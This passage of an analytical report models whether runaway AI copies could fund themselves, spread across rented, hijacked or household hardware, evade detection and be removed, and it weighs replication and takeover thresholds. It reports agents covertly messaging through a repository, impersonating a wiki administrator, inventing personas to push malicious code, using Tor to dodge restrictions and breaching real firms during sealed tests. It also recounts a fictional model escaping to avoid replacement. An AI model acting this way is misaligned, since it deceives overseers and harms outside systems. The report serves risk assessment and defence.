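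| *RepliBench* (2025) | Obtaining resources, separately | Getting weights out, separately | Separately | Staying running, separately | No separate component |
| *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) | No | No; agents already had access | Yes, their own | Avoiding shutdown, separately | Yes; harsher machines, separately |
| Air and colleagues (May 2026) | No | Yes, on easy targets | Yes; Qwen models copied their own, Claude and GPT copied Qwen's | No | Yes, to different flaws |
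| Guan and colleagues (June 2026) | No | Yes, on varied targets | Agent program in the main runs; its own model, separately | No | Yes, including to newly published flaws |
| Zhou and Freeman (October 2026) | No | Only with some security steps removed | Yes, Llama 3.1 8B under the direction of GLM-5.2 | No | Yes; varied hardware and inherited notes, separately |

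## Whether runaway copies could pay their way, grow and be shut down

Segerie thinks nobody could remove every runaway copy of an AI model, whereas Ngo thinks people would hunt the copies down. No experiment has settled this, and both could be right. Defenders could shrink a population of copies without ever finding the last one, just as public health campaigns can make a disease rare without eliminating it. Whether defenders succeed depends on what the copies earn, what they cost and how long each one lasts.

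### A simple growth model

Suppose that each copy spends everything it earns above its running cost on making more copies. Then, for each copy in the population:

new copies per hour = (income − running cost) / set-up cost

losses per hour = 1 / expected lifetime

Income and running cost are in dollars an hour, and lifetime is in hours. The population grows only if new copies outpace losses, which means that this ratio has to be above 1:

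R = (income − running cost) × lifetime / set-up cost

Qu and colleagues described the same race between new copies and takedowns, but without prices. In an invented example, a copy costs $24 to set up and $1 an hour to run, and survives for a week (168 hours) on average.

| Income per hour | Time to pay for a new copy | R | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | Never | 0 | Halves about every 5 days |
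| $1.10 | 240 hours | 0.7 | Halves about every 16 days |
| $1.20 | 120 hours | 1.4 | Doubles about every 12 days |
| $1.50 | 48 hours | 3.5 | Doubles about every 2 days |

Segerie put the tipping point where income passes running cost. In this example the tipping point is slightly higher, at about $1.14 an hour, because the copies must also earn enough to replace the ones that people remove. He was right that the change could be sudden, since a 9% rise in earnings, from $1.10 to $1.20, makes the number of copies grow instead of shrink.

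Defenders can shrink the population without finding every copy, as long as they remove copies faster than the rest can pay for replacements. A copy that earns $1.20 an hour needs 120 hours, or five days, to pay for a new one, so cutting the average lifetime from seven days to less than five would be enough.

A few well-hidden copies can make the population much harder to shut down. Suppose one new copy in ten ends up somewhere nobody looks and lasts 1,000 hours, while the other nine last 60. The average lifetime is 154 hours, so at $1.20 an hour the population grows (R ≈ 1.3). If defenders halve the lifetime of the exposed copies to 30 hours, R falls only to about 1.06, so they would do better to search the places they neglect.

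### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that a copy's savings remain available after it is shut down. If each copy instead saves on its own and loses its money at shutdown, a copy earning $1.20 an hour must survive for 120 hours before it can buy a successor. With a constant risk of shutdown, it has a 49% chance of lasting that long and leaves an average of 0.96 successors instead of 1.4, so the population shrinks. Copies could avoid this by keeping their money in a shared account, but investigators could try to trace that account.

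Chance matters a lot when there are few copies. If copies are made and lost at random at the rates in the $1.20 example, a single escaped copy and all its descendants will die out 71% of the time. If ten copies escape independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 3%. The disappearance of one escaped agent is therefore weak evidence that later ones will disappear too.

Copies may also be lost in groups, since those that use the same hosting company or leave the same trace could nearly all disappear in a day. In the $1.20 example, a population that lost 90% of its copies would need about 40 days to recover, so a loss of that size every month would keep it shrinking.

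Growth also could not continue at the same rate for long. At $1.20 an hour, one copy would on average become more than a billion within a year, but the copies would run out of customers, victims or processors long before then. The model holds everyone's skill constant, but defenders would learn, and so would the copies, through selection or by keeping notes.

### Rented computers

Processors that can run a capable model cost much more than $1 an hour. Palisade's figure of $5 to $8 an hour is $44,000 to $70,000 a year for each copy. Downing (2026) reports in *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* that a firm rented four data-centre chips for $13,200 a month to run a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That is about $18 an hour, or nearly $160,000 a year.

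Plenty of people earn that much, and AI agents can now do a lot of the same work, but customers can buy AI too. The firm's chips cost about twice as much as its bill for Claude, and its set-up couldn't beat DeepSeek's own list price. A runaway copy that rented its own chips and sold ordinary work would therefore be competing with a company that sold similar work for less. It would need some advantage, such as an unusually good harness, or have to turn to fraud. Both are possible, but Claude Opus 4.7's failure to earn anything in METR's test suggests that agents were not close to managing either in early 2026.

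If a copy could reliably earn more than its rent, growth could be very fast. With a running cost of $8 an hour, an income of $10 an hour, and the same $24 set-up cost and one-week lifetime as before, R would be 14. Defenders would have to cut the average lifetime to less than 12 hours to stop the growth. Raising the set-up cost might work better. If every new account also required a convincing false identity that cost $500, R would fall to about 0.6.

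An agent can avoid renting chips by paying a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI for each query. The agents in *Personality Self-Replicators*, which consist of about 50 kilobytes of text, can work this way. They cost almost nothing to set up, so they could grow on a very small profit. However, the company could cut them all off once it learned to recognise them.

### Stolen data-centre chips

An agent that takes over someone else's processors pays no rent, so it doesn't need an income. For such an agent, R is the number of suitable machines each copy takes over before somebody removes it. Zhou and Freeman call data-centre chips a clear, high-value target for this kind of malware.

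An agent that occupied a four-chip server would cost the owner about $3,000 a week in lost rent at the price Downing's firm paid, so the owner would have good reason to look for it. The agent could try to run only when the chips were idle, but it would then work more slowly and might still show up in the power readings.

How quickly an owner has to react depends on how easily the agent can find its next machine. Palisade's longest chain made three copies in less than three hours, but the researchers had prepared the targets. If suitable machines were as easy to find in the real world, an agent could copy itself many times before an owner who checked once a day noticed it. If finding one took a month, owners could stop the growth by removing copies within a week or two. Nobody has published a measurement of how long this search takes, and it is probably the most important unknown about this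 route.

Strong models can also run outside data centres, though slowly. *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026) describes a home server running Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at 3.11 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. The server uses two gaming graphics cards and a type of high-capacity memory that needed its own fans. An agent would find very few machines like this to take over, and the owner of one would probably notice if it slowed down.

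### Household devices

Cheap household devices are far more numerous, and many have poor security. For their October 2026 study, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes at about $55 each. According to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, much too little for the 26-billion-parameter model they wanted to run. They connected the boxes to a local network and gave each one two of the model's layers, the stages of calculation that produce a token. Each box did its part and passed the result to the next.

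This worked, but the model produced only 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. A model in a data centre can produce that many within minutes. The researchers had set up the boxes themselves rather than having an agent do it. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) quotes their conclusion: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

The researchers then considered what many such boxes could do. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), had infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. Two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with 15 boxes per copy. 华尔街见闻 gives their combined output as 80,000 tokens a second, which it equates to that of 40 Nvidia H100s, an older data-centre chip.

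The total of 80,000 doesn't match the measured speed. At 0.39 tokens a second each, 133,000 groups would produce about 52,000 tokens a second, equal to 26 H100s on the same conversion. A group might produce more by handling several queries at once, since most of its boxes are idle while one works, but the article doesn't explain the 80,000 figure.

Both figures are small. Renting 40 chips would cost about $180 an hour, even at the rate Downing's firm paid for a newer chip. An agent that took control of the devices in two million homes would therefore have about as much computing power for running a model as a small company can rent. This supports Ngo's view that runaway copies would fall far behind AI companies. Such a botnet could still do harm in other ways, such as by flooding websites with traffic.

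Boxes in different homes would probably perform worse than those in the experiment, because they would have to exchange data over the internet. Their owners also switch them off. If each box in a group of 15 were available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be available only 46% of the time. The group would need spare boxes, which would reduce the number of copies.

The researchers expected a household replicator to double in a matter of days. To double in five days, a group like theirs would have to take over another 15 boxes while writing only about 170,000 tokens, or 11,000 per box. That would be difficult if the model had to work out every break-in from scratch, but easy if it could write a program once and reuse it. With a reused program, the replicator would spread quickly only among similar devices, much as older worms do, and would slow down whenever it reached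 an unfamiliar one.

A model small enough for a single device would avoid the problems of working in groups, but such models are unreliable. Saxton tested a 1-billion-parameter model on the small computer that controls the lights in his house. It wrote about 13 tokens a second and followed simple rules, but when he asked it to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of devices, it produced the command anyway. The 4-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 gigabytes of memory, more than the 3 gigabytes the computer had free. He tried only six prompts in one evening, so the test is weak evidence about small models in general, but it illustrates the trade-off between a model's size and where it can run.

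### How long the agents of 2026 went unnoticed

A copy's lifetime is the hardest part of the growth model to estimate. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents accessed outside systems without permission, and these incidents give some idea of how long people take to notice.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes three of them. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had communicated by using part of a software repository as a message board. They left more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. Cotra, who helped investigate the incident for METR, had expected only a few agents to have escaped their test environment.

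Other OpenAI agents had used an old German-language wiki in a similar way. On 26 May they began editing under an administrator's name, in one case from an account whose name contained a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "e". The public learned of this only in early September, although OpenAI seems to have known for many months.

An agent that UK AISI was testing invented several people to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The agent had tried to get round restrictions by using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and this set off a security alert at the institute that helped expose it.

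Anthropic's models also broke into three real organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet access, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026). One model uploaded malware, which 15 systems downloaded and ran before someone removed it. Anthropic took months to discover another incident, which happened in January.

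Delays this long would give a self-sustaining population time to grow. In the invented example, copies earning only $1.10 an hour would decline in number if they lasted a week, but R would be 6 if they lasted two months. Companies can also search their own records for signs of an agent's activity, whereas a copy on a stranger's server might leave no record that anyone would think to check.

However, none of these accounts describes a self-sustaining copy. The agents ran on computing power that OpenAI, Anthropic or UK AISI controlled, and could do nothing more once the operator ended the job. The malware on the 15 systems was a program that a model had uploaded, not a copy of the model. The incidents show that detection can be slow, but they are poor evidence of how hard it would be to remove runaway copies, because removal is much easier when the operator owns the machines.

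### Detecting, blocking and removing copies

Copies are easiest to detect when they have to move a lot of data. Even a small model's weights take up gigabytes, and according to 华尔街见闻, internet providers could notice a television box that suddenly began to transfer that much. Size alone may not be enough to identify a copy, because a box that streams films downloads several gigabytes in an evening, but large uploads would be more suspicious. Security specialists told Live Science that traffic monitoring is more promising on a company network. It is nearly useless against an agent that consists of 50 kilobytes of text.

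Identity checks would do most to slow down agents that rent computers. Agents seem able to get past weak checks, since in the incidents they opened accounts under false names on a wiki and in a software project. A cloud company could ask for much more, such as a passport, a verified bank account and a video call. An agent could still buy a stolen identity or pay someone to open the account, but that would raise its set-up cost and create a witness. The checks would not stop agents that run on stolen machines, and one careless provider with enough capacity could undermine them.

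Patching security flaws can stop older worms such as WannaCry. It is less effective against a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built, which devised a new attack for each target, but it still leaves fewer machines open to attack. Suppose each copy tries ten machines before someone removes it. If it can take over 14% of them, R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 1.4. If patching halves that share, R falls to 0.7, and the number of copies shrinks because R is below 1. As with vaccination, defenders can stop the spread without protecting every machine.

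Household devices are the hardest to patch, because many makers of cheap devices never issue updates. Britain has banned weak default passwords on new devices, which should help as people replace their old ones. The devices in Anthropic's replication test had a similar weakness, since they required no password.

The most direct response is to switch off the hardware. A company that sells access to a model can close the accounts of agents that rely on it, and a cloud company can stop a rented server. Both can act within minutes once they identify the copy. The owner of a hijacked machine can delete the copy, but must also close the route it used to get in, or another copy may follow. Removing copies from television boxes would require reaching millions of people who don't know they have a problem. Eradication seems achievable for copies that depend on a few companies, but unlikely for copies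 on household devices, which are also the least powerful.

### Measures against a worldwide rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice if all of this failed.

One way to shut down runaway copies would be to detonate nuclear weapons in space, whose electromagnetic pulses can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Buildings would protect many of the computers inside them, but the damage to power grids could be enormous. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

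Another option is to shut down the internet. Large networks constantly exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach, and if the operators of the biggest ones withdrew these announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these operators are outside the United States. The US government might find it easier to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which helps computers turn website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers have their headquarters in the country. Most look-ups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies of the records had expired. But a capable AI could keep its own list of numerical addresses and carry on. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,500 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even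 a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

The remaining option is to release specialised AI tools. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Others would find and delete it. Nobody has built such tools, and they might also get out of control.

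Vermeer concludes that existing technical measures are unlikely to be reliable or effective. This supports Segerie's claim that some AI systems would be impossible to remove, but only for very powerful ones. Vermeer assumes an AI that has spread around the world, controls important systems, can survive without people to maintain its hardware, and threatens humanity or the US government. Vermeer also deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, despite thinking they would probably be an essential part of any strategy. These measures would matter most against the first runaway copies, which would be much weaker and might depend on a few providers.

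Governments would also need to identify the cause of an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second round, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. RAND reports that identifying the source was a key need because the international response depended on it. Officials who suspect a foreign government will prepare to retaliate against it, even though they may need its help to switch off machines in its territory.

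A week's delay would matter little if the copies were growing slowly. In the $1.20 example, the population would be about one and a half times as large after a week, whereas a population that doubled every day would be 128 times as large. Vermeer recommends that governments coordinate and plan before a crisis. They could agree on how to share evidence about runaway copies and which authority in each country could order a provider to shut the copies down.

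## Whether replication comes before takeover ability, and what that does to the safe range

Whether the replication threshold comes too early or too late depends on the order in which models gain abilities. The threshold works best if models become useful first, then able to replicate, and only much later able to take over. If the order varies between models, a developer could find that its model can't replicate even though the model can do grave harm.

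### A single scale of capability

Suppose one number measured how capable a model is, and each task required a certain score. Keeping a few servers running and paid for takes roughly the skills of a decent software engineer. Overcoming the governments, companies and armies that would resist a takeover takes far more skill. Models would therefore become able to replicate before they could take over.

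Some evidence supports this picture. In the Fudan experiment, only models above a certain score on a general benchmark managed to copy themselves, so general ability and replication skill seem to rise together. A successful takeover also has to include the ability to keep running, because an AI system can't hold lasting power if people can still switch it off. But the system might gain that ability last, for instance by seizing control of the data centre it already runs in, so a model could fail a replication test shortly before it took over.

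Even if replication always came before takeover ability, the size of the gap between them would still be unknown. A benchmark can rank two models by capability without showing how much more capable either would have to become to threaten a government.

Results on individual tasks are another reason to doubt that one number is enough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work, so a model could be excellent at installing software but very bad at noticing that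 someone is investigating it.

### Size, cost, secrecy and defences

A model also needs more than skill. Its size affects how easily it can move and what it costs to run, and its developer may keep the weights secret. People outside the developer may have strong or weak defences. A trusted model inside an AI company can also do things that would be much harder from a rented server.

Greater skill makes a model better at both surviving on its own and doing grave harm, but which ability comes first can depend on the model. Suppose, with invented skill scores out of 100, that a small open-weight model needs 50 to survive on its own and 90 to do grave harm. At 60, it can spread but can't do much damage. A large model with secret weights might need 85 to survive outside its developer but only 70 to do grave harm from inside, so at 75 it can do grave harm but can't yet spread.

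Defences can also reverse the order. If cloud companies check identities carefully and owners patch their machines, a model needs more skill to survive outside its developer, but these measures do very little to stop a model from sabotaging research inside it. So as society gets better at stopping runaway copies, real-world replication arrives later and becomes less useful as a warning of danger inside the company. A replication test on a fixed set of weak targets avoids this problem because the targets don't improve.

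### A small model that spreads

The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that Palisade tested has already spread through a chain of prepared servers without help. Anyone can download its weights. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, they take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on one good gaming graphics card.

No experiment shows what a large population of such models could do to a government, so the view that they would be too weak is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to about this size made mistakes when they had to combine the steps of replication, and a takeover would have many more steps. The copies would also face people with access to much more capable models.

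Small models are improving quickly, and a small model of 2028 may match a large one of 2026. This matters a good deal for harms that don't require the best model available. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous even if better models exist, because the weapon works just as well. Takeover depends more on how capable a model is relative to its opponents. A small model in 2028 that matched the best models of 2026 would face defenders using the best models of 2028. It could keep spreading for years without getting close to taking over, provided that the gap persisted and the defenders used their advantage.

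The gap might not persist if governments paused the development of the largest models. The advantage would also be of little use if the defenders' own models were misaligned and would not help. One commenter on Segerie's post argued that the situation would look frightening if a model that could replicate also had even a moderate ability to train successors, and that evaluators would struggle to rule out that ability because there are so many ways to train a successor. A population of small models on cheap hardware seems unlikely to do this kind of research well, though nobody has tested that either.

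For small models, the replication threshold probably comes well before takeover ability. It could still be the right threshold for someone who mainly wants to prevent a permanent criminal nuisance.

### A large model that stays

AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, gives some idea of how hard they would be to copy and run. At the same compression, its weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes. An agent that could smuggle 10 gigabytes a day out of a data centre unnoticed would need 140 days to move a model of this size, compared with a day and a half for the small Qwen. Running the copy would take at least ten of the data-centre chips that Downing's firm rented, for about $33,000 a month. Because Kimi K3 is open-weight, an agent could download it instead, but would still have to find the chips.

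A large model with secret weights may therefore remain unable to leave the company long after it has the skill to do so. Some evidence, though limited, suggests that danger inside the company can come first. In early 2026, small rogue deployments inside the company already seemed plausible, though Claude Opus 4.7 could not earn any money outside it. The claim that such a model could go on to do *grave* harm from inside is still an inference.

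Unlike a replication test, a skilled person can find gaps in a company's monitoring before a model can exploit them. According to 80,000 Hours, a specialist spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was an evil Claude and trying to work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught.

A model too large to spread easily can still spread a smaller one. In Anthropic's October experiment, GLM-5.2 stayed on its server and directed the spread of a much smaller model. A large model inside an AI company might do the same, and the small copies could remain after the company cut their connection to the large model. They would be much less capable without its direction.

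The large-model case weakens replication more as a threat model than as a benchmark. An evaluator can measure a huge model's replication skills by having it install a small model, as Palisade did with Claude and GPT. If a model needs similar skills to do grave harm inside the organization that developed it, the test is still useful as a warning, even if the model never escapes. The test is less useful when the harm depends on skills that replication hardly uses, such as choosing good research directions.

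### Dating replication by task length

METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max treated rogue replication and AI research automation as precursors to takeover. The threshold for research automation was AI that made researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise caused a rapid intelligence explosion. METR thought the overall risk of takeover was likely to be low if a model could do neither. But it acknowledged that undetected sabotage at AI companies or other institutions could contribute to a takeover without either precursor.

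METR then estimated how much OpenAI's models might improve in six months if trends continued. Its deliberately pessimistic estimate was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it expected most such calculations to give less than 20 hours. It judged that this would still be too short for either precursor. An agent hiding from the police or fraud investigators would have to be very reliable, and agents did much worse in messy situations than on software tests. Some could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

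Some online discussions cite METR as the source for a 40-hour minimum horizon for rogue replication. The 20-hour figure is a more reliable guide to METR's view, but it means only that METR considered horizons below 20 hours too short. A model with a longer horizon would not necessarily be able to replicate.

Models soon approached that range. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In January she had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 was already close to METR's pessimistic figure for April, though that figure was for OpenAI's models. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

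A rough extrapolation gives some idea of the level in December 2026. METR has found doubling times of about seven months over the long run and about four months more recently. Starting from 12 hours in February, ten months of progress would give:

12 × 2^(10/7) ≈ 32 hours, or 12 × 2^(10/4) ≈ 68 hours

Both results are above 20 hours, but only the faster trend passes 40. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would widen the range for December to between 14 and 156 hours, so passing even 20 hours is probable but not certain.

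METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Its title continues that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially at some work that a computer can check, but did worse at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

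Other tests from the same month fit this pattern. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the strongest public ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A runaway agent would need a lot of this kind of judgement. It might have to decide whether a customer was an undercover investigator, or whether to abandon a server that still seemed safe, and it might not find out for weeks whether it had chosen well. Late-2026 models have probably passed the task length that METR once considered too short for replication, but that length is measured on checkable work, so it is weak evidence about whether they could survive a serious search.

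### Which precursor comes first

Research automation may arrive before anyone shows that a model can sustain itself outside the lab. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably exist at some point in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human team in the world without AI. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

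They changed their forecast largely because of METR's estimate of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up. That estimate is uncertain, and they admit that they published the forecast quickly and may have made modelling errors. METR (2026) was more cautious about existing models. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

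In a fictional alternative timeline inspired by *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo helped write, runaway AI copies begin spreading in mid-2026. For more than a year they are not capable enough to be a major concern, and events at the leading AI company proceed much as in the original. Then, in October 2027, a far more capable model learns that the company plans to replace it, and escapes. None of the 2026 incidents described above involved self-sustaining copies, so the timeline's opening date looks too early.

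In another scenario, several weak agents escape and infect computers. Governments respond by taking control of computing and telecommunications, and websites require users to prove they are human. The agents change society but don't come close to ruling it. The outcome is much worse in scenarios where the first known escape involves an extremely capable model. In one, the escaped copies cooperate with the model still inside the company. That model continues to improve while running on the company's chips, so the copies don't have to overcome their shortage of computing power.

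Each writer chose the order of events, so these stories aren't evidence about which order is likely, but they do show why the order matters. Weak runaway copies would give people a reason to strengthen their defences before a stronger model escaped, though people might also get used to the copies and stop worrying. The scenario with two cooperating groups also suggests that escape and danger inside a company could combine rather than come one after the other.

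### Three places to draw the line

A developer could treat a model as dangerous once it completes the steps of replication on weak targets, once it could sustain a population of copies against active defenders, or only once it could take over. In the table, the developer is assumed to withhold any model it treats as dangerous.

| Line | Models above it in late 2026 | Useful work given up | Danger remaining below it |
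|---|---|---|---|
| Completes replication steps on weak targets | Evidence: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several Qwen models, at differing success rates. Inference: Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Most advanced agent work, including programming, cyber defence and much safety research | Help with weapons, and mass persuasion |
| Sustains a population against active defenders | Evidence: none shown, because nobody has tested it. Inference: small models are probably below; the strongest are uncertain | None if today's models are below it; otherwise the strongest agents | Sabotage inside the developer, research automation and criminal misuse |
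| Can take over | Evidence: none shown, and no direct test exists. Inference: probably none | None of the work that today's models do | Everything short of takeover, including lasting populations of copies |

The lowest line is the easiest to test, and it is fairly safe to infer that newer models are above it, because they are generally stronger than those that passed Palisade's test, although some might refuse the task. But with this line, the safe range would have ended very recently, just as models were becoming useful for harder kinds of safety research. If the line is set at a 50% success rate, Opus 4.5 was below it in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 was above it three months later. Around that time, METR still considered models clearly below the bar at designing evaluations. A developer that had withheld every model above the line would have missed most of the improvement since then.

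The middle line matches the threat of runaway copies much better, but it is the hardest of the three to place. The ability that earned OpenAI's Astra a critical rating for cybersecurity would help an agent steal hardware, while Astra's weak results on judgement suggest that it might not keep that hardware for long. These findings don't settle whether Astra is above the line. Model size also makes the line harder to place, because a model might be able to run a population of small copies but not to move its own weights. Until someone tests models against active defenders, a cautious developer can't honestly claim that its strongest model is below this line.

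Drawing the line at takeover ability preserves the most useful work. The evidence that current models are below that line is indirect. It consists of their poor judgement, METR's finding that rogue deployments were not robust in early 2026, and the lack of any sign that a model could overcome organised resistance. METR's finding also predates the strongest models. A developer would need to stop some distance below the line. Nobody has established that takeover ability corresponds to a known time horizon. Even if it did, an error of a factor of 2.3 in measuring horizons would alone require a margin of about 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months of progress at the recent rate.

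The level of capability needed for takeover can change, however, because Carlsmith defines the upper end of his range by what AI systems could do given the countermeasures in place. Closer monitoring, stronger limits on what a model can access and independent checks on its research all raise the capability it would need to take over from inside its developer. These measures could widen the useful-but-safe range without making the model less capable, as long as the developer adopts them before they are needed.
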